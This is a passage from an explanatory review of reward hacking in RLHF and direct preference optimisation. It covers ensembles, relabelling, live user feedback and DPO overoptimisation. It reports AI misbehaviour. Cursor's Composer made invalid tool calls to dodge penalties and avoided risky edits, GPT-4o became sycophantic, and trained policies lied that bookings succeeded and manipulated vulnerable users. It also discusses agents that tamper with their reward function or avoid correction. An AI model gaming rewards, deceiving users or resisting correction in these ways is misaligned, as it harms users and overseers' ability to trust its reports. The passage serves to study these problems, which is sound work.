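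The edit raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by an average of 21.1 percentage points. Finetuning the reward models on a mixture of general comparisons and examples from the benchmark raised it by only 7.4 points. However, the edit also cut GRM-Llama-3.2's accuracy on the mathematics questions of another benchmark from 36% to 29%. It requires examples of the flaw, so it can't correct the score of a response like C before someone has noticed the problem.

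### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that developers train separately and use together. Where the models disagree, at least one must be wrong, so training can use the lowest score or subtract a penalty for disagreement. Suppose three reward models agree on A and B but score C at 3.85, 0.2 and −0.5. If training uses the lowest score, the best policy at a penalty weight of 0.5 writes C only 0.2% of the time. If all three score C at 3.85, the ensemble gives no protection, and the best policy again writes C 93% of the time.

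Reward models often share errors because they learn from the same comparisons. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) review the earlier evidence in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Coste and colleagues (2024) found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking in experiments with a gold reward model, but Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) found that policies still exploit misleading features when every member of the ensemble rewards them.

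Ono and colleagues compared an ensemble of three reward models with plain reinforcement learning and with their new method, SignCert-PO. They tested four policies on summarisation and two on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions. They used a gold model to measure how often each policy's responses beat human-written ones.

| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Plain reinforcement learning | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
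|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

On general instructions, plain reinforcement learning left both policies worse than they started, and the ensemble prevented most or all of the loss. On summarisation, the ensemble did worse than plain training every time. The team made the ensemble's members smaller than the single reward model to keep the total size comparable, but larger members did not help in the case the team checked. Four of the six ensemble results come from a single run, so their exact values are uncertain.

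### Correcting for uncertainty

SignCert-PO needs only one reward model. In the version of reinforcement learning that Ono and colleagues use, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. An error does the most damage when it puts a response on the wrong side of the average, because training then reinforces a response it should suppress.

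For each response, the method calculates how much the weights in the reward model's final layer would have to change to move the response across the average:

radius = distance of the score from the group's average / distance of the features from the group's average

A small radius means a slightly different reward model would have pushed the policy the other way. Training multiplies the usual update for each response by 1 − ε/radius, where ε is the size of error the developers want to guard against. If ε is 0.2, a response with a radius of 1 keeps 80% of its influence. At a radius of 0.2 it has none, and below that the update reverses direction.

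SignCert-PO did better than plain reinforcement learning in five of the six tests. The exception was the summarisation test with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, where it scored 66.0% and a method that changes how the reward model is trained scored 78.3%. The team chose every method's settings by checking results against the gold model, which developers training on human judgements don't have. SignCert-PO's advantage shrank when the reward model had more training data. With a very small KL penalty, the gold reward collapsed under both plain training and SignCert-PO.

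The formula also suggests that a reward model can appear reliable when it is badly wrong about a response, because the radius grows with the distance between the response's score and the average. Response C's score is far above those of A and B, so the method would leave most of C's influence in place unless C's features are also very unusual.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds uncertainty into the reward model by replacing fixed features and weights with probability distributions. The distribution over features represents ambiguity in people's preferences, and the distribution over weights represents what the model has not learned.

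Their model also requires features and weights to be zero or positive, and training pushes most of them towards zero. Each score should then depend on a few identifiable qualities, and less on incidental ones such as length or style. Duan and colleagues report that this substantially reduces overoptimisation. But favouring few features doesn't help the model distinguish a real quality from a misleading one that predicts the votes equally well.

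### Do fresh labels solve the problem?

Developers can also show people the policy's new outputs and refit the reward model using their judgements. If people compare C with A and B and judge it as good as B, C's score falls from 3.85 to 0. At a penalty weight of 0.5, the best policy then writes C 0.6% of the time and A 84% of the time.

Researchers disagree about how far fresh feedback solves the problem. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 essay by Adam Gleave of FAR AI, accepts that it helps but warns that a policy may exploit the reward model faster than people can correct it. One critic replied that an exploitable reward model only means developers need more labels. On this view, the reward model only has to be right, on average, about what the current policy writes, and each batch of labels allows a little more optimisation.

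This argument assumes that exploits will appear among the outputs that people check. That is a safe assumption for common exploits. A random sample of 100 responses from the starting policy has an 87% chance of including C, and once C makes up 93% of the output, people are very unlikely to miss it. An exploit that works on one prompt in 100,000 could escape notice for much longer. The judges must also recognise an exploit when they see it, or their labels will reinforce it.

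The number of labels needed depends on how well each correction generalises. If marking down one overlong answer teaches the reward model to stop overrating length, a few labels can correct many errors. But Gleave argues that if people have to correct each exploit separately, the reward model saves so little work that developers might as well train the policy directly on human feedback.

Evidence is mixed on whether new training data can fix a reward model's errors. In the Pong experiment by Christiano and colleagues, labels collected during training prevented failures that labels collected beforehand did not. In the finetuning tests by Liu, Bo and colleagues, the better of two data mixtures raised RM-Mistral's accuracy on targeted flaws from 68% to 84%, but the largest InternLM2 model improved only from 73% to 75%. The benchmark supplied fewer than 160 training pairs, so the finetuning tests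 cover only small corrections.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of relabelling. Suppose developers divide the same total distance d into k equal stages and refit the reward model before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward increases by

b × d × ln k

Each doubling of the number of stages therefore helps by the same amount. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions, and they expect the formula to fail when the stages become very short. The rule from Aouad and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because it covers only comparisons that developers choose in advance.

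The critic also expected the number of labels needed to keep falling, because larger models tend to learn more from each label. Gao and colleagues found some support for this. Above the threshold of 2,000 comparisons, larger reward models generally improved faster with more data. Gleave doubts that the trend will continue, because current training may mostly bring out abilities that a model already has. Teaching a model to do a task better than any person could require much more reinforcement learning, which would give the policy many more opportunities to exploit the reward model.

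Developers can help people keep up by pausing training or taking smaller steps between rounds of labelling, but this gives up some of the speed that made a reward model attractive. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that language-model developers often updated their reward models during training, but the updated models still gave high scores to gibberish, so developers also needed the KL penalty.

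Gleave also worries that rewarding bad behaviour, even briefly, may have lasting effects. Training might strengthen a part of the policy that works against its developers' aims, and later corrections might train that part to avoid detection instead of removing it. The critic saw no reason why temporarily exploiting a reward model should change the policy's behaviour elsewhere, and expected such failures to be harmless and easy to notice.

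That expectation is reasonable for gibberish but less reasonable for legal advice without its caveats, because such advice could pass for a good answer. Neither side offered an experiment on lasting effects. To test for them, researchers would have to let a policy exploit a reward model, correct the reward model, continue training, and compare the policy with one that had never learned the exploit.

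To reduce this risk, Gleave suggested training the policy for a while, collecting judgements of its outputs and refitting the reward model. Developers would then discard the new policy and retrain the earlier version on the corrected rewards, repeating the cycle until people approved of the result. The final policy would never have received rewards for the exploits that people caught. Gleave expected this to need many more labels than ordinary RLHF, and proposed using the number of extra labels to measure how serious the problem is.

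## What happens when people's reactions are themselves the reward?

Using people's live reactions as the reward avoids a reward model's prediction errors but not people's errors of judgement. It also lets the policy act on the people whose reactions train it, so the policy may be able to raise its reward by changing those people.

### TAMER: a reaction as a verdict on the last action

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes an early algorithm called TAMER. A trainer watches a program act and presses one key to approve or another to disapprove. TAMER fits a model that predicts the trainer's reaction to each possible action, and the program always takes the action with the highest predicted approval. After each reaction, TAMER adjusts the model to reduce the gap between the predicted and actual reactions. If the trainer does nothing, the model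 stays the same, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

Most reinforcement learning chooses actions by the total reward they lead to over time, whereas TAMER chooses them by the next reaction alone. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer already takes an action's later effects into account, so each reaction is a full judgement of what the program just did.

Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris. By the third game, it cleared an average of 66 lines. Another learning program that Knox and Stone cite needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. Methods that searched through whole policies cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most trainers stopped reacting by the end of the fifth game because they thought they couldn't improve the play further.

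TAMER is a borderline case of live human reward because its model of the trainer is a small reward model. This model can make prediction errors, but the trainer sees the resulting action almost immediately and can correct it.

### COACH: a reaction as a comparison with usual behaviour

TAMER's designers suspected that trainers raise their standards as a program improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people's reactions depend on what the learner usually does. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing forbidden squares. Depending on the worker, the dog's first two walks were bad, alright or good. Every worker then saw the same third walk, which avoided the forbidden squares but took a detour.

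On a scale from −50 to 50, workers who had seen bad walks gave the first step of that third walk an average of +9.8, while those who had seen alright walks gave it −18.3 and those who had seen good ones gave it −10.8. On average, workers praised the step only when it was an improvement on the walks they had already seen.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore designed COACH, an algorithm that treats a reaction as an estimate of the advantage:

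advantage of an action = expected total reward after that action − expected total reward under the policy's usual behaviour

In the earlier example, response A has a reward of 0.85 and B has 0. If the policy writes each half the time, its average reward and A's advantage are both about 0.43. Once it writes A 90% of the time, A's advantage falls to 0.09 and B's becomes −0.77. A trainer whose reactions follow the advantage gradually stops praising A but strongly criticises a return to B.

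COACH uses each reaction to change the policy directly:

change in parameters = learning rate × reaction × gradient of ln π(action)

Here π(action) is the probability the policy assigned to the action, and the gradient is the direction of parameter change that makes the action more probable. Praise therefore makes the action more likely, and criticism makes it less likely. MacGlashan and colleagues prove that if the reactions equal the advantage, this reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) found that COACH can still behave sub-optimally, and proposed a variant that provably converges for three different meanings of feedback.

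One of COACH's designers used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, the robot learned only the three simpler behaviours and tended to forget what it had learned earlier. In one test, the trainer gave many rapid rewards for staying still near the ball, then later a single reward for the same action. TAMER treated the single reward as a lower score, and the robot moved away. Under COACH, any praise strengthens the action. The comparison was informal, used one expert trainer and did not report how many times each test was repeated.

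### Why the number of reactions limits training

The robot needed few reactions partly because its policy only had to choose among five actions, using hand-built image features. Training a language model takes far more feedback. One InstructGPT run used about 256,000 scores, which would take people about 4,300 hours to supply at one per minute. A second run would take another 4,300 hours, because live reactions apply only to the responses that prompted them.

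Individual reactions are also noisy. Suppose a change to the policy raises the share of responses that users approve of from 50% to 52%. Each version would need about 5,000 reactions before the difference was twice its standard error, the usual threshold for telling a real improvement from chance. Training directly on reactions requires collecting enough new ones to average out this noise.

Companies with popular products can collect reactions from their users at little extra cost, which makes live human reward more practical for them.

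### Training a coding model on its users

Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses this approach to train Composer, its model for writing and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) is the company's own account of the method. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' interactions with it, and converts users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases the new version. A full cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version being updated. Jackson and colleagues still describe the signal as noisy and say that progress requires large batches.

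Cursor ran an A/B test of versions of Composer 1.5 among its users. It reports that after training on users' reactions, the model's edits remained in their code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Cursor reports no sample sizes or margins of error, and no comparison with a reward model.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file, so Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the model has a 20% chance of success. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

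In the second exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on its edits. This was harder to notice because asking clarifying questions is often useful. Cursor saw that the model was editing less often and changed the reward.

Both exploits relied on errors in the rules that turned users' behaviour into rewards, and neither required the model to fool a user. Removing the reward model therefore doesn't remove every gap between the reward and what people think. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to hide, and that each exploit works like a bug report. This is plausible for code that visibly fails, but real users give less protection against faults they don't notice.

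Developers can use live reactions alongside other rewards. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), also from Cursor, describes reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions, with rewards for qualities such as correctness and concise code.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares people's reactions with a reward model more directly. It describes tests of each signal, and of a mixture of the two, on live users of a video recommendation system.

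| Change in users' behaviour | Reward model | User reactions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Watch time | +0.537% | +0.610% | +0.118% |
| Videos viewed | +0.505% | +0.647% | +0.647% |

User reactions did slightly better than the reward model on all three measures. But these measures record engagement, which is close to what the reactions record. The measures can't show whether users were better off, or whether the system had learned to exploit their habits.

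### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the release started. The company's post-mortem supports a more limited conclusion than the one commentators often draw, that the incident was a failure of training on user feedback.

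OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes in the update, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The post describes this as an early assessment and reports no test that removed the changes one at a time, so it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

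OpenAI doesn't say whether it used a reward model to turn the ratings into rewards for the policy, but its description of the training suggests that it did. During reinforcement learning, the policy wrote new responses and the training program rated them. No user had seen those responses, so any reward based on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings had to be predicted in some way. The incident is therefore probably not a case of live human reward in the strict sense.

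Direct reactions would not necessarily have prevented it. OpenAI also tried the update on a small group of real users before the full release, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users. Even a reward model that predicted these users' approval perfectly would have favoured the update. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

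*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes similar problems with another deployed chatbot. Its developers trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. When the developers compared whole versions of the chatbot, these predictions agreed well with their ordinary reward model. But they judged the predictions unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and friendly goodbyes were common, so the thumbs-up predictor learned to favour flattery.

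Users also tended to skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it after the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. Composer's exploit went the other way because asking a question avoided a penalty. How developers treat a missing reaction can therefore matter as much as how they treat the reactions they receive.

### Training on users who can be manipulated

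*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a policy learns if some users reward harmful behaviour. The policy started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained language model with 8 billion parameters. Other language models played the users and rated its responses. The researchers trained the policy to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and repeated this with new conversations after each update.

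The training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), needs only separate positive and negative examples, not paired responses or a reward model. The researchers tested four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
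| Advice about trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. In the first version, every user was open to manipulation, which is unrealistic for the therapy-style conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated that test with only 2% of users vulnerable. The descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The policy learned to encourage harmful wishes in them and continued to respond appropriately to the rest.

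A calculation shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose vulnerable users approve of a harmful reply 90% of the time and a good reply 50% of the time. Other users approve of the harmful reply 10% of the time and the good one 70% of the time. The table shows the average approval when 2% of users are vulnerable.

| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Harmful replies to everyone | 11.6% |
| Good replies to everyone | 69.6% |
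| Harmful replies to vulnerable users only | 70.4% |

Targeting vulnerable users raises average approval by less than one percentage point, so a developer who watches only the average could easily miss it. But approval rises by 40 points in conversations with those users, so training strongly rewards the policy for treating them differently if it can recognise them.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the change. The policy trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently on them than it had before training. Adding safety examples improved the policy's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

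The researchers also used a language-model judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the policy from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned to discourage users from booking instead, which the judge was less likely to catch.

The users in this study were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them vulnerable, so the results show what training can do with such users but not how common such users are. Williams and colleagues found similar problems with larger models and in preliminary tests of a different training method, so the results don't seem to depend on one model or on KTO.

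They also identify an advantage of paid annotators. A policy usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its response, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But a chatbot can learn a lot about a user during a conversation and adapt to that person.

### The incentive to change the judge

The booking lie exploits what a user doesn't know. A system might also gain by changing what a person believes, feels or wants, so that the person reacts more favourably later. The argument that training encourages this has five premises:

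1. The system's reward depends on a person's reaction.
2. The reaction depends on the person's beliefs, mood and expectations as well as on how well the system did.
3. The system's behaviour can change those beliefs, moods or expectations.
4. Some of these changes increase the reward more than doing the task better would.
5. Training gives the system credit for the increase, even though it comes after the behaviour that caused it.

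If all five are true, training makes the system more likely to change the person in these ways, even if it doesn't intend to manipulate anyone.

The first premise is true by design. The virtual dog experiment supports the second and third, because earlier walks changed people's reactions to the same step by up to 28 points. A system that maximised its total praise might gain by starting badly and lowering people's expectations, if the later praise outweighed the early criticism.

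The fourth premise depends on the task. If the booking tool is broken, no honest answer will please a user who wants a ticket. The fifth depends on how far back training gives credit. TAMER gives an action no credit for reactions it might earn later, so training doesn't reward it for making the trainer more generous in future. In the harmful-advice conversations, the policy received credit for encouraging an action that led to higher ratings later. However, Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. When they extended the training to conversations of up to ten steps, it became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly.

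Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal version of the third and fourth premises. They define an instrumental goal as an event that a system can cause and that would increase its reward, and they use cause-and-effect diagrams to find possible instrumental goals. A system can have an instrumental goal of influencing a person's feedback only if a path leads from its actions through that feedback to its reward. Even then, the diagram alone can't prove that the system has one.

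In their example, a simulated agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change its reward function by standing on certain squares. It earns the most reward by avoiding the user, changing the function to reward both objects, and collecting both.

### When updating a reward model creates the same problem

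Developers often refit reward models to new judgements during training. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses systems that learn a reward function while trying to maximise it. It compares such a system to a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Becoming a banker would earn a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor would earn 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". By asking the mother, the child chooses the easier goal while appearing to learn which goal is right.

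They call a learning process riggable if the system's actions can change the reward function it should expect to learn. Uninfluenceability, a stronger condition than being unriggable, requires the reward function to depend only on facts about the world that the system can't change. If both parents would always give the same answer, the child could discover the answer but not choose it.

A riggable process can also give a system a reason to avoid feedback. In one of their simulations, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, but until the agent asks, it gives the two careers equal weight. Going straight to the banker's prize therefore appears to be worth 4.9, after a small penalty for moving. Under the reward function that either parent would have given, it earns −0.1, while going straight to the doctor's prize would have earned 0.9.

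Refitting an ordinary reward model doesn't necessarily create this incentive. Suppose developers score each response with the current reward model, update the policy, and only later collect new judgements. A response that makes people more generous in the next round earns no extra reward for that, so the fifth premise is false for influence across rounds.

The problem returns if training also counts rewards that arrive after the people or the reward model have changed. For example, a chatbot might talk to the same user for weeks and be rewarded for keeping them satisfied. Training could then reinforce things the chatbot did in early conversations that made the user easier to please. Putting a reward model between the user and the policy wouldn't remove this incentive if the reward model was still being updated on the user's later reactions.

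Even without such an incentive, refitting can reinforce a response that convinces people of a false claim.

A fixed grader limits one part of this problem. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes regularly refitting a reward model to a stronger language model's grades of the policy's latest responses. Training updates the policy and the reward model but not the grader. A response might still mislead the grader, but it can't change how the grader judges later responses.

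People can't stay fixed in this way. Everitt and colleagues consider agents that evaluate their plans using only their current reward function. Such an agent gains nothing by making the function easier to satisfy, but it may try to prevent a correction if it anticipates how the correction would change its later actions. An agent that instead plans as though its current reward function will always guide its actions has no reason to seek or avoid a correction, provided that the reward function doesn't affect the world in other ways.

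Armstrong and colleagues propose rewarding a system according to the feedback people would have given if it had never influenced them. The system would then gain nothing by changing people's opinions. But developers would have to estimate what people would have said, and the system might ignore a correction that people decided on only after seeing its behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs.

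Developers can approximate this approach by asking people who don't use the system to judge individual responses. A response can still mislead the rater, but the policy can't have influenced that rater in earlier conversations.

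## Does direct preference optimisation avoid reward hacking?

DPO trains a policy without a separate reward model, so the policy has no such model's errors to exploit. Researchers already disagreed in 2023 about whether this prevents reward hacking. In the discussion of Gleave's essay for FAR AI, the critic who trusted fresh labels predicted that DPO would completely resolve the concern about exploitable reward models. Gleave suspected that DPO only made the problem implicit, because it derives from the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF. He wasn't confident, and suggested studying DPO with an experiment like the one Gao and colleagues used to measure overoptimisation.

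In the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues asked how overoptimisation would show up in their method and whether a slight drop in performance in one of their experiments was an example of it.

### From a reward to a loss

Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on RLHF, derives DPO in four steps. The first is to find the policy that maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty. For a single response y, the quantity to average is

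r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π(y) is the probability of y under the policy and π_ref(y) its probability under the reference policy. Because r(y) is the same as β ln(e^(r(y)/β)), the two terms combine into

−β ln(π(y) / (π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)))

The product in the denominator is the reference probability, reweighted by the reward. These products don't add up to 1, so the next move is to divide them by their sum, Z. In the example of the 70–30 vote, with both responses equally likely at the start and β = 0.5, the product is 2.72 for A and 0.5 for B, so Z is 3.22. If q is the rescaled distribution, the objective becomes

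β ln Z − β × KL divergence of π from q

Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is q. It writes A with probability 2.72/3.22, or 84%.

The second step solves the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. For the policy that writes A 84% of the time, the implicit reward is 0.26 for A and −0.59 for B. Adding β ln Z, which is 0.59, to each gives back the original rewards of 0.85 for A and 0 for B.

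Z is a sum over every response the model could write, so nobody can calculate it for a real language model. The third step removes Z because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both contain the same β ln Z, which cancels. In the example, the difference is 0.26 − (−0.59) = 0.85, which explains the vote.

The last step puts this difference into the loss for training a reward model:

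−ln σ(β ln(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − β ln(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)))

Minimising this loss changes the policy directly. Each comparison raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. Both changes are scaled by β times the probability that the implicit reward currently gives to the opposite choice, so comparisons that the policy gets wrong count for more. Once the gap reaches 0.85, each vote for A has a weight of 0.3 and each vote for B a weight of 0.7. The seventy votes for A then balance the thirty for B, and training stops at 84%.

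### When every vote goes the same way

This balance requires votes for both A and B. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) notes that real preference datasets usually contain one judgement of each pair, or at most a few. If developers had asked only one of the 100 people, there would have been a 70% chance that the single vote favoured A. In that case, the loss would keep falling as the odds of A over B grew, and no finite odds would minimise it.

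Fisch and colleagues prove that this happens for any positive β, provided that no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. A larger β slows the process but doesn't change the outcome. Real networks share parameters between responses, so the proof describes an idealised case. The researchers argue that this case is closer to practice than it seems, because policies have billions of parameters and are trained on far fewer comparisons.

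A reward model trained on a single comparison also tends to widen the reward gap without limit. But developers can restrain the reward model before they train a policy on it, and reinforcement learning then applies the KL penalty separately. If the reward gap stopped at 3, the best policy at β = 0.5 would favour A by about 400 to 1, which is extreme but finite. According to Raheja and Pochhi, the KL constraint in DPO holds only at the optimal solution and doesn't restrain the policy before training reaches it.

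Identity preference optimisation (IPO) prevents the odds from growing without limit by giving them a target. In Lambert's version, the loss is

(ln(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − ln(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) − 1/(2β))²

The loss now penalises going past the target as much as falling short of it. Raheja and Pochhi give a version with a target of 1/β, which is equivalent to halving β in the formula above. The table compares the best policies under DPO and Lambert's version of IPO for different votes, starting from equal probabilities with β = 0.5.

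| Votes for A | Share of A under DPO | Share of A under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% | 60% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 69% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 73% |
| 100% | approaches 100% | 73% |

The same β has a different effect in each method, so the table doesn't show that IPO is always more cautious. With a β of 0.1, a unanimous vote would take IPO's share of A above 99%. But IPO's answer barely changes between 99% and 100% of the votes, while under DPO the odds of A rise from about 10,000:1 to infinity. A single missing vote for B therefore affects IPO much less.

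Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Williams and colleagues used to train policies on simulated users, changes the data instead of the target. Its loss has one term for responses that people labelled good and another for those they labelled bad, so a developer could use one user's thumbs-up for a response and another user's thumbs-down for an unrelated one. Raheja and Pochhi explain that the two terms are asymmetric to reflect loss aversion, the tendency in Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory for people to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. KTO lets developers train on the reactions that products already collect, but any flaws in those reactions also affect the training.

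### Responses outside the data

The 84% figure assumes that the policy can write only A or B. Suppose it can also write C, the response that none of the 100 people saw, with the same starting probabilities as before. The DPO loss depends only on the odds of A over B, so policies that give C very different probabilities can all minimise it.

| Policy | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | DPO loss | KL divergence |
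|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Mostly A | 84% | 15% | 0.6% | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Mostly C | 8.4% | 1.6% | 90% | 0.61 | 3.2 |

Under the policy that mostly writes C, C's implicit reward is 2.8 points higher than A's, although nobody has judged C. This is nearly the same error as in the earlier example, where a reward model overrated C by 3 points and reinforcement learning turned it into 93% of the output. Here the loss neither favours nor corrects the error. The full KL-penalised objective would separate the two policies, because the one that mostly writes C is much further from the reference. DPO can't measure this distance from A and B alone. Raheja and Pochhi describe a hybrid method, HyPO, that addresses this by adding a KL penalty measured on the policy's new outputs.

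A's share fell from 49% to 8.4% in the last row, even though A won the vote. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, which means that the preferred response loses probability during training along with the rejected one. The loss still improves as long as the rejected response loses probability faster. Lambert shows this in a real training run of Olmo, a 1-billion-parameter model, where the gap between preferred and rejected responses kept widening while the preferred ones could become less likely. In the idealised case that Fisch and colleagues analyse, a policy can minimise the loss while giving almost all its probability to responses that never appear in the data and almost none to any of the preferred responses.

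*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives a smaller example. If one person prefers the first of two responses and another prefers the second, the loss requires only that the policy make the two equally likely. A policy that writes each half the time meets this requirement, but so does one that never writes either and always gives a third response.

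To check whether the effect also occurs outside large language models, they built a small decision tree with three choices at each step and trained a simple network on a single recorded preference between two paths. With DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, the network moved substantial probability to paths outside the data, and the two recorded paths became less likely.

Displacement isn't always harmful. Developers usually finetune the reference policy on the preferred responses before they run DPO, so those responses resemble its typical output. Any policy that moves away from the reference will, on average, make that output less likely. In experiments with language models, Rafailov and colleagues found that quality rose at first as the preferred responses lost probability, and fell only after they had lost more. The damage depends on where the probability goes. A policy that moves some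 probability from A to a better response has improved, but we can't tell from comparisons of A and B whether this has happened.

### Testing the two predictions

The main experiment in the 2024 study resembles the one Gleave had suggested. The researchers trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference, which amounts to a larger KL budget. GPT-4 then compared the policies' summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset, and the policies' win rate served as the gold reward.

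With all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The policies with larger budgets did best after training on only a quarter of the data. They then got worse while moving further from the reference, even though they had not seen any comparison twice. Ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises repeated examples, can't easily explain such an early decline.

Policy size mattered more under DPO than it had under reinforcement learning. The 1-billion-parameter models began to overoptimise almost immediately and moved furthest from the reference model, while the largest models were more robust. Gao and colleagues had found that a larger policy exploits a fixed reward model about as much as a smaller one does, but that larger reward models are harder to exploit. The two results are compatible because under DPO the policy and the implicit reward model are the same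 network, so a larger policy also means a larger reward model.

IPO generally stayed closer to the reference model than DPO at the same setting and overoptimised less. The largest IPO model showed little or no decline. SLiC did about as badly as DPO, even though its loss stops falling once the preferred response's implicit reward exceeds the other's by 1. Overoptimisation therefore can't be explained entirely by a loss that keeps falling as the odds of the preferred response grow.

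The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also described the win rates under direct training, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well as the formula. The data therefore support win rates that rise and then fall as the KL divergence grows, but don't clearly favour this formula.

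Part of the decline came from length. Rafailov and colleagues found that a response's length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and under tighter KL budgets. They suggest that a policy with little capacity to change relies on the simplest feature that predicts the votes. Adding a length penalty didn't prevent overoptimisation and may even have made it worse, so the policies were overusing other features too.

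Developers can't easily tell from the training statistics when to stop. For DPO and SLiC, the win rate had little relation to either the loss or the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. For IPO there was a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. To find where the win rate peaks, someone has to judge the policy's new outputs, which is some of the work that DPO was meant to save.

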